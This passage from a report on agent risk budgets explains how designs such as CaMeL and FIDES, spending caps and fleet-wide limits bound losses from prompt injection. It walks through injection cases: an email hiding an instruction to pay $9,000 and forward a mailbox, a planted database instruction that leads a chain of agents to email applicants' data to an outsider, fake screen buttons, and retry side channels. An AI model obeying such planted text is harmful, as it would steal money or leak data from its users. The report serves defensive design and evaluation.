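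An agent in the example fleet has all three properties. The company could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | What the agent could still do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay invoices from approved senders | A thief who takes over an approved sender's mailbox |
| Access to private data and payment systems | Sort and answer public enquiries | Misleading or offensive replies |
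| Power to act | Read mail and draft payments for a person to release | A person who approves a theft |

Meta describes the reduction in severity as deterministic, but this holds only if software outside the model keeps the agent from having the excluded property, because a model that has been told not to make payments may still be able to make them. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that the rule doesn't address an agent's honest mistakes. It gives no figures for how many tasks an agent can no longer complete under the rule.

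An agent can sometimes move from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal data. Dongol proves a related theorem. Suppose that, at the moment the agent first reads untrusted content, the enforcer permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. An injection that tries to call a tool then reveals only what the agent's ordinary work could have revealed. If the agent instead loses its tools a step after reading the content, the injected call can happen in between.

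An agent in the fleet would therefore pay the invoices that staff have already approved, give up its payment tool, and only then open the day's mail. It could not pay a new invoice until a later session with no memory of that mail. The theorem covers leaks, not theft, but an agent without a payment tool cannot steal either. The theorem guarantees protection only relative to an agent that follows the same plan and ignores every injected instruction. If the company has told its agents to send their calendars to anyone who requests a meeting, a thief can still get a calendar by requesting a meeting.

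### Tracing a malicious email through CaMeL

A company often wants an agent to act on what it reads, and withdrawing the agent's tools prevents this. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead separates the choice of actions from the untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

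Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice that a paper supplier emailed today. The user's company owes $400. An attacker has sent an email in the supplier's name with a hidden instruction to state the amount as $9,000, pay it to the attacker's account and forward the whole mailbox.

1. The planning model writes a program with four steps: find the supplier's email, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's directory, and pay. It has not seen the email.
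2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in a variable marked as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for a single number. The hidden instruction works, but this model has no tools, so all it can do is return the wrong number, 9,000.
4. The interpreter marks this number as untrusted because it came from the email. The account number came from the directory, so it remains trusted.
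5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the company's policy. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data, so the interpreter refuses.

The instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect, because nothing in the program forwards mail. But the fixed program alone would not have prevented the overpayment. If the planning model had written the program to take the account number from the email as well, the program would have sent the attacker $9,000 without deviating from its plan. CaMeL therefore needs policies on data as well as a fixed plan. The policy in this example would also block a genuine $400 invoice, since that amount comes from an email too. To pay it automatically, the company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order.

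CaMeL protects against an attacker who can write anything the agent reads, but it trusts the user and the tool descriptions. It guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, but the text can still affect which of the plan's steps run. For example, if the plan pays urgent invoices at once and sends others for review, the contents of an email can determine which happens.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Across five models, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If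 an agent opens an email and finds that the invoice is in a second attachment, an ordinary agent can open that attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that possibility.

The experiments used CaMeL without any policies on data. The cost for the example fleet would probably be higher, because its policies would also refuse some legitimate payments.

### Gaps in CaMeL and later versions

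CaMeL protects a single agent, but that protection can fail when agents instruct one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

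Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness for some user requests if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and for data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

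On a set of simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last result is weak evidence for multi-CaMeL, because the attacks came from a fixed set and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent used the route that multi-CaMeL closes, which is better evidence.

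The interpreter has gaps of its own. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that it can miss an indirect influence. Suppose a program starts with "pay today" set to yes and changes it to no if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays yes and the interpreter still marks it as trusted, although the email's author determined it. The paper also points out that whether a policy blocked an attempt can leak information. If each retry let an attacker test one yes-or-no question, 20 retries would be enough to identify a six-digit code. Both gaps are bugs in the enforcer, so engineers can fix them, but a company that relies on the bound has to know about them first.

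CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules about the whole run, such as "no payment before someone has confirmed the order". Ordinary CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it may discover a violation only after earlier steps have taken effect. If CaMeLoT finds a forbidden path, it describes the path to the planning model, which tries again. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

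*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a program with branches for what the screen might show, and another model reads the screenshots. A fake button can still steer the agent into the wrong branch, so the adapted version adds a check for signs of attack in what the second model reports. This check makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not limit the harm if one does.

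### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results arrive. It labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive labels among them, so a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision nor its details. The second allows the agent to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data. Under these policies, a single untrusted email would soon block most actions, so FIDES stores such data in variables whose contents are hidden from the planning model. The planning model can pass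 a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or query a quarantined model about them.

The answer's format limits how much an attacker can influence the planning model. A free-text answer could contain a new injection, whereas a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept one-bit answers from untrusted data, even for consequential actions. Whether this is safe depends on the question. A wrong answer to "Does this invoice match our order?" may cost $10,000, and a thief who can get the same wrong answer from every agent still takes $100 million.

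FIDES stops direct copying of confidential data to unauthorised readers, even if an attacker has written some of the agent's input, but those readers can still infer some of the data from the agent's actions. For example, if an agent emails the lawyers only when a contract contains a certain clause, someone who sees that an email went out learns something about the contract. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing all inference would block most useful work.

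With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With its policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Neither comparison shows how many tasks a company would lose by moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES with its policies on.

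### Losses that a spending cap misses

A spending cap does not stop an agent from leaking data, such as a patient's records or the terms of a planned merger. Limiting the volume of outgoing data helps little, because a password takes up only a few bytes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent confined to approved channels can still leak data if one of those channels is email, since an injection can make it write a plausible message that contains the secret.

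Operators can bound a leak by limiting what the agent can read and who can receive its messages. If each agent can open only its own user's mailbox, one compromise exposes one mailbox, although an attack on the whole fleet still exposes 10,000. If agents can write only to addresses on a list that staff maintain, an outsider has to find a way to read one of those mailboxes to get the leaked data. FIDES's policy on readers similarly controls who may learn something but not how much they learn.

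A compromised agent can also send fraudulent emails to customers from the company's real address or accept a contract on the company's behalf, and these harms need their own limits. The company could cap the number of new recipients per day and have agents send commitments only as drafts. These measures limit the number of harmful messages, but someone still has to judge how bad the worst permitted message would be.

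### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods can also provide guarantees, but under a condition that attackers can break. Conformal risk control uses past cases with known outcomes, called calibration data, to choose a setting such as the largest payment an agent may make without approval. Let *R*(λ) be the average loss in *n* past cases at setting λ, and let *B* be the largest possible loss in one case. If loosening the setting never reduces the loss, the method chooses the loosest setting for which

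(*n* × *R*(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The expected loss in the next case is then at most the target. For the fleet, $730,000 a year spread over 36.5 million payments is 2 cents per payment. With *B* at $10,000, the company would need about 500,000 past payments without a loss to guarantee even that average.

Quantile risk control bounds the tail of the loss distribution instead of the average loss. In its simplest form, it uses the largest of 299 independent past losses, which is, with 95% confidence, at least as high as the 99th percentile. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, bounding the loss exceeded in one case in a million takes about three million cases.

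Both guarantees hold only while new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. A thief who writes a new kind of email breaks this condition, and the company may not notice until it has lost money. A bound on the average payment also doesn't limit the total loss when a single email sent to every agent makes 10,000 payments go wrong together. The fleet-wide limit of $1 million an hour holds in both situations. Within that limit, the statistical methods are useful for setting approval thresholds against honest errors, such as misread invoices, which occur at more stable rates than attacks.

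## Setting and dividing a risk budget

The example company could limit its fleet's payments to $100,000, $1 million or $10 million an hour. To choose, it has to decide how large a loss it will tolerate, and how often. A risk budget is the maximum frequency a company sets for losses of a given size. The company can divide this budget among deployments, actions or safeguards.

A risk budget is a decision about how much risk to accept, such as a rule that losses from a fleet-wide attack may occur at most once in 1,000 years. The rule can be too strict or too lax, but it can't be false in the way that the 0.5% yearly chance of such an attack could be, because that figure is an estimate that evidence could prove wrong.

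AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes one capability threshold, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If the example company cut each agent's ceiling from $10,000 to $1,000, the fleet's worst loss would fall by 90%, but its model would still reach the same capability thresholds.

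A budget also needs a period and a scope. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm can look low per interaction and high per year. Researchers at Princeton University expect autonomous agents in critical areas to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. If only thefts count as failures, the example fleet exceeds that range, with one theft in 500,000 payments. It still has 73 thefts a year and could lose $100 million in an afternoon.

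### How other fields set their limits

Regulators of hazardous industries often use a frequency-severity curve, a graph of how often accidents of a given size or larger may occur. Many draw two lines on it. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and those below the lower line are broadly acceptable. The operator must reduce risks between the lines until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

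The slope of the curve reflects how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. For example, a company might tolerate losses of $10 million or more once in 1,000 years. If the curve requires losses ten times as large to be ten times rarer, the company can tolerate losses of $100 million or more once in 10,000 years. If it requires them to be a hundred times rarer, the limit is once in 100,000 years. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep curve favours designs that cannot cause very large accidents. Regulators disagree widely about the level of the curve. Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. An AI company can therefore borrow the method from other industries, but they have no agreed level for it to adopt.

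In aviation, each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an overall aim of fewer than one accident in ten million hours from all the aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at no more than a hundredth of that rate, or once in a billion hours.

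*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the target to one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years of continuous flight. Test flights cannot confirm such a rate, so aviation relies heavily on evidence about the design. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers must assume that any single component fails during a flight, however unlikely, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. They must also assume further failures, unless the combination is extremely improbable. The software standard DO-178 requires a development process in which engineers can trace each step. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way.

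Industrial control systems use safety integrity levels. Engineers assess what a dangerous failure would cause, then use that to set a target failure probability and decide how rigorous the development must be. Evidence about the development process helps show that a system meets its target when testing alone might not. The Princeton researchers recommend this approach for agents. It would suit a short program that enforces a payment limit much better than the agent's language model, because engineers can't trace a model's behaviour back to written requirements. Nuclear analysts also lack data, so they break accidents into smaller events and ask experts to estimate the probability of those that have no record.

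### A budget for the example fleet

Suppose the example company accepts at most a 0.1% yearly chance, or once in 1,000 years, of losing more than $10 million in a single event. Under the common-shock model, the fleet has a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that costs $100 million, five times the chance the budget allows. The company could comply in three ways.

| Change | Condition for meeting the budget | Evidence that would verify it |
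|---|---|---|
| Make the attack less likely | A yearly chance of at most 0.1% | About 3,000 years without such an attack |
| Add a fleet-wide payment limit | The limit holds in at least four out of five attacks | 14 realistic drills without a failure |
| Reduce permissions | No agent can lose more than $1,000 | An inspection of permissions and tests of the enforcer |

A more robust model or a better filter could make the attack five times less likely, but by the rule of three, the company would need 3,000 years of records without the attack to show this. Laboratory tests can show that known attacks work less often, but they can't estimate how many times a year an attack that nobody has written yet will occur.

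The fleet-wide limit is easier to verify because it can fail quite often and still meet the budget. If it holds, the attack costs $3 million. If it fails in one attack out of five, the yearly chance of losing $100 million is 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. Fourteen drills without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 20%, as long as the drills resemble real attacks. Every three hours, a person renews the fleet's permission to pay, and this check can also fail. If the person overlooks the theft three times in a row, the loss reaches $12 million.

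If each of the 10,000 agents can lose at most $1,000, the fleet can lose at most $10 million, however likely the attack is. The company would verify the $1,000 limit by reading the permissions in force and testing the software that enforces them. The drawback is that agents couldn't pay larger invoices, so people would have to.

A limit that fails in one attack out of five meets this single-point budget but not a full curve. If the company tolerates a loss of $100 million only once in 10,000 years, the limit may fail in at most one attack out of 50, which takes 149 drills without a failure to show. The steeper line allows only one failure in 500 attacks, which takes about 1,500 such drills. Automation could make even that many drills practical.

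### Dividing the budget by cause

The simplest division gives each cause of loss a share of the total frequency. The company could allow 0.05% a year for payments to new accounts, 0.03% for changes to suppliers' bank details and 0.02% for everything else. If each cause stays within its share, the chance of a large loss is at most 0.1% a year, even if the failures tend to happen together. This is because the chance that at least one event occurs never exceeds the sum of the events' separate chances.

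*CENTRY* (2026) divides an AI system's risk budget additively among its data, hardware and models, and tracks how much of its share each uses. But some losses involve more than one part. If poisoned data causes a model to obey an attacker, the data and model teams could each assume that the loss counts against the other's share.

Separate shares can also prevent sensible trade-offs between risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old test because one risk exceeded 30, but its total of 70 is within the new limit.

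### Dividing it among safeguards

When an attack has to pass several safeguards, the company multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, and each probability should be conditional on the attack having passed the earlier safeguards. Suppose the company tries to meet its 0.1% budget with the filter from the earlier example, which stops 95% of all attacks but only 70% of those that fool the model. The filter misses 30% of the attacks that fool the model, so it reduces the 0.5% chance of a fleet-wide attack to 0.15%, which exceeds the budget. If the company assumed independence, it would multiply by 5% instead and get 0.025%, a quarter of the budget.

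To avoid relying entirely on such products, the company could adopt a rule like aviation's, requiring that no single failure, whether of the model, the filter or the payment limiter, can lead to a loss above $10 million. With the original $10,000 ceilings, the fleet passes if only the model fails, because the limiter still works, and if only the limiter fails, because no agent is stealing. But the limiter exists to protect against a fleet-wide compromise, so the company should also consider the model and the limiter failing together. In that case, reduced permissions would keep the loss at $10 million, provided separate software enforces them.

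### Dividing expected shortfall among deployments

A company can also state its budget as an expected shortfall and charge each deployment for its part in the worst outcomes. The usual method is Euler allocation. If every deployment doubles in size, the total expected shortfall doubles too. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, a measure with this property equals the sum of each part's size multiplied by the rate at which the measure grows with that part. For expected shortfall, this gives

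contribution of deployment *i* = E[*Lᵢ*, given that the total loss is in its worst 1%]

Suppose a company uses AI agents for invoices, refunds and purchasing. The invoice and refund agents share a model, and each year there is a 1% chance of an attack on it that costs the company $6 million through the invoice agents and $4 million through the refund agents. The purchasing agents run on another model and have a 1% yearly chance of losing $4 million. For simplicity, assume the two events never occur in the same year.

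| Deployment | 99% expected shortfall alone | Contribution at 99% | Contribution at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | $6 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Refunds | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Purchasing | $4 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Sum | $14 million | $10 million | $7 million |

Refunds and purchasing are equally risky on their own, but refunds lose money in the same years as invoices. The worst 1% of years are those with the attack on the shared model, so purchasing contributes nothing to risk at the 1% level. Euler allocation therefore gives managers a reason to move agents off a shared model.

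However, purchasing's contribution is zero only at some levels, and only while the deployment stays close to its current size. At the 98% level, the worst outcomes include the purchasing losses, and purchasing contributes as much as refunds. If the purchasing agents tripled in number and could lose $12 million, they would cause the company's worst years and its whole 99% expected shortfall. A manager who expanded purchasing that much because its contribution was zero would exceed the budget. The company also has to estimate which deployments fail together, and its records are least informative about that part of the loss distribution.

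### Spending the budget over time

Exposure uses up a frequency budget whether or not a loss occurs. If the danger is constant, three months of operation use a quarter of the year's allowance, and three quiet months do not earn any of it back. The same applies within one task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives the largest number of steps an agent may take before its chance of a given failure exceeds a tolerance ε:

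*K* = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

Here *e* is the chance of the failure at each step and *h* is the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason. With *e* at one in a million, *h* at 1% and a tolerance of 1 in 20,000, the agent may take up to 68 steps. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 or more, no limit is necessary, because the chance that the failure occurs before the run ends is only 1 in 10,000 even without one. The formula assumes that both chances stay constant, but an attacker's email can easily change them.

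Software can also keep a running total of possible losses in money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. A price alert prompts them all to try to buy at once. Before each order, software outside the agents adds a high estimate of the order's unrecoverable loss to a shared account, and refuses the order if the account would exceed its limit. Losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 simulated runs with only the individual caps, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and in none with the shared account.

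An alarm worked less well. It stopped the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance, but when losses were reported late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the orders had already gone through. This favours refusing actions in advance over halting the agents after a loss.

The account is only as accurate as the amounts it charges for each action. When the alert also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Regular resets also help patient attackers, since 72% of a campaign spread over three periods got through. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) similarly charges each action against a shrinking reserve, and downgrades or escalates actions that exceed what is left.

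### Observations that should halt a deployment

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a gauge for frequent failures. The gauge weights observed failures by severity, divides them by the number of requests and compares the result with an allowed rate. The status is "healthy" below 50% of the budget and "breached" above 100%. The gauge could read zero until a fleet-wide attack had already taken the money, so the company needs earlier signs of such an attack.

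Clusters of compromises are one such sign. At 73 independent compromises a year, two would fall in the same clock hour by chance about once every three years, and three about once every 1,200 years. The company could investigate after two and halt payments after three, since a common cause would then be far more likely than coincidence. This rule works only if the company detects compromises within the hour, for example from refused payment orders.

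If the company replays an attack that compromised one agent and finds that it also works on most of 200 simulated copies, it has found a fleet-wide attack before the attack has taken full effect. The company should then stop the fleet from reading outside mail until it has a defence. It should also halt payments if the limiter fails a drill, because the budget calculation assumes the limiter works.

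A loss above $10 million should stop the deployment even though the budget allows one every 1,000 years. Suppose the company thought there was a 90% chance that the yearly risk was 0.1% and a 10% chance that it was 5%. If the loss occurs in the first year, the chance that the yearly risk is 5% rises to about 85%. The company should resume the deployment only after it has found the cause and recalculated the risk.

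### Proposals for AI thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They argue that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

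*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, develops the link between the two kinds of threshold. It combines a risk tolerance with indicators of danger and of how well safeguards work. For any tolerance and level of danger, the safeguards must achieve a certain minimum. In the example fleet, the tolerance is 0.1% and the danger is 0.5%, so the payment limit must hold at least 80% of the time.

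Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, describe how to estimate the risk. They split it into scenarios and steps, ask experts for a range at each step, relate those ranges to a model's test scores and simulate the total. The result can be, for example, the probability that damage in a year exceeds a given amount. They acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when losses have a heavy tail, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average. This is a serious gap for a budget that concerns only rare, large losses, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

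Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and compare it with $1 billion, a figure from US state laws on catastrophic risk. Their central estimate is that a developer of a highly capable model would have to reduce exposure to 1.5% of what public access would create, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The estimate scales with the world's total cybercrime losses, which they put at $500 billion but could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They call their inputs illustrative and note that the laws' $1 billion refers to one incident, not a yearly average.

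Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability, and they want each system checked against it with a statistical test. Their test excludes deliberate attacks, so a certificate based on it could cover an agent's accidental errors but not prompt injection.

No developer appears to have published a numerical loss budget for agents. The closest figures are xAI's targets for its models, which are to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). These targets are for test scores and don't specify the frequency or size of losses. Another framework defines its critical level as "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores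 it 0% for quantified tolerance. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described developers' thresholds as mostly qualitative or based on capabilities.

### Objections to risk budgets

Critics can fairly say that a budget of one in 1,000 years encourages people to give estimates more precise than their evidence supports. The example fleet's 0.5% is an assumption. If experts put the true figure anywhere from 0.02% to 2%, the fleet might be using anywhere from a fifth of its budget to 20 times its budget. A single estimate would not show that range.

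The company can respond by requiring compliance at the top of the range, 2%. The fleet-wide limit may then fail in at most one attack out of 20. Showing this takes 59 clean drills instead of 14, so large uncertainty about attacks adds only 45 drills. Murray and colleagues also defend using numbers because others can test them. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute than a forecast that it will rise tenfold.

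Budgets can also become permission to take risks. A company whose risk is half its limit may remove safeguards until it reaches the limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold gives companies an incentive to underestimate their risk. The ALARP rule addresses the first problem. Even at the permitted 0.1%, the fleet-wide attack would cost an average of $100,000 a year. If a payment limit costs $20,000 a year and removes nearly all of that loss, the company must install it even though it already meets the budget. The rule doesn't stop a company from lowering its estimates, so someone else has to check them. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

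The hardest objection to a risk budget is that it exposes people who never agreed to the risk. The example company chooses its budget and profits from the agents, but a customer or supplier may bear the loss. Safety regulators partly address this by setting stricter limits for outsiders. Risktec (2007) gives the generally accepted maximum yearly risk of death as 1 in 1,000 for site workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* adds that limits for individuals prevent one person from bearing an unfair share of the risk, which a limit on the group's total can't do. The company could likewise cap what any one outsider can lose and set aside money to repay them. Repayment is a poor remedy for leaked medical records, so it may be fairer to give the agents no access to such records.

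A budget can also be a hard limit, such as "no more than $3 million may leave between checks". This limit doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, and an auditor can test whether it holds by running drills. The company still has to justify the $3 million to the people who could lose it.
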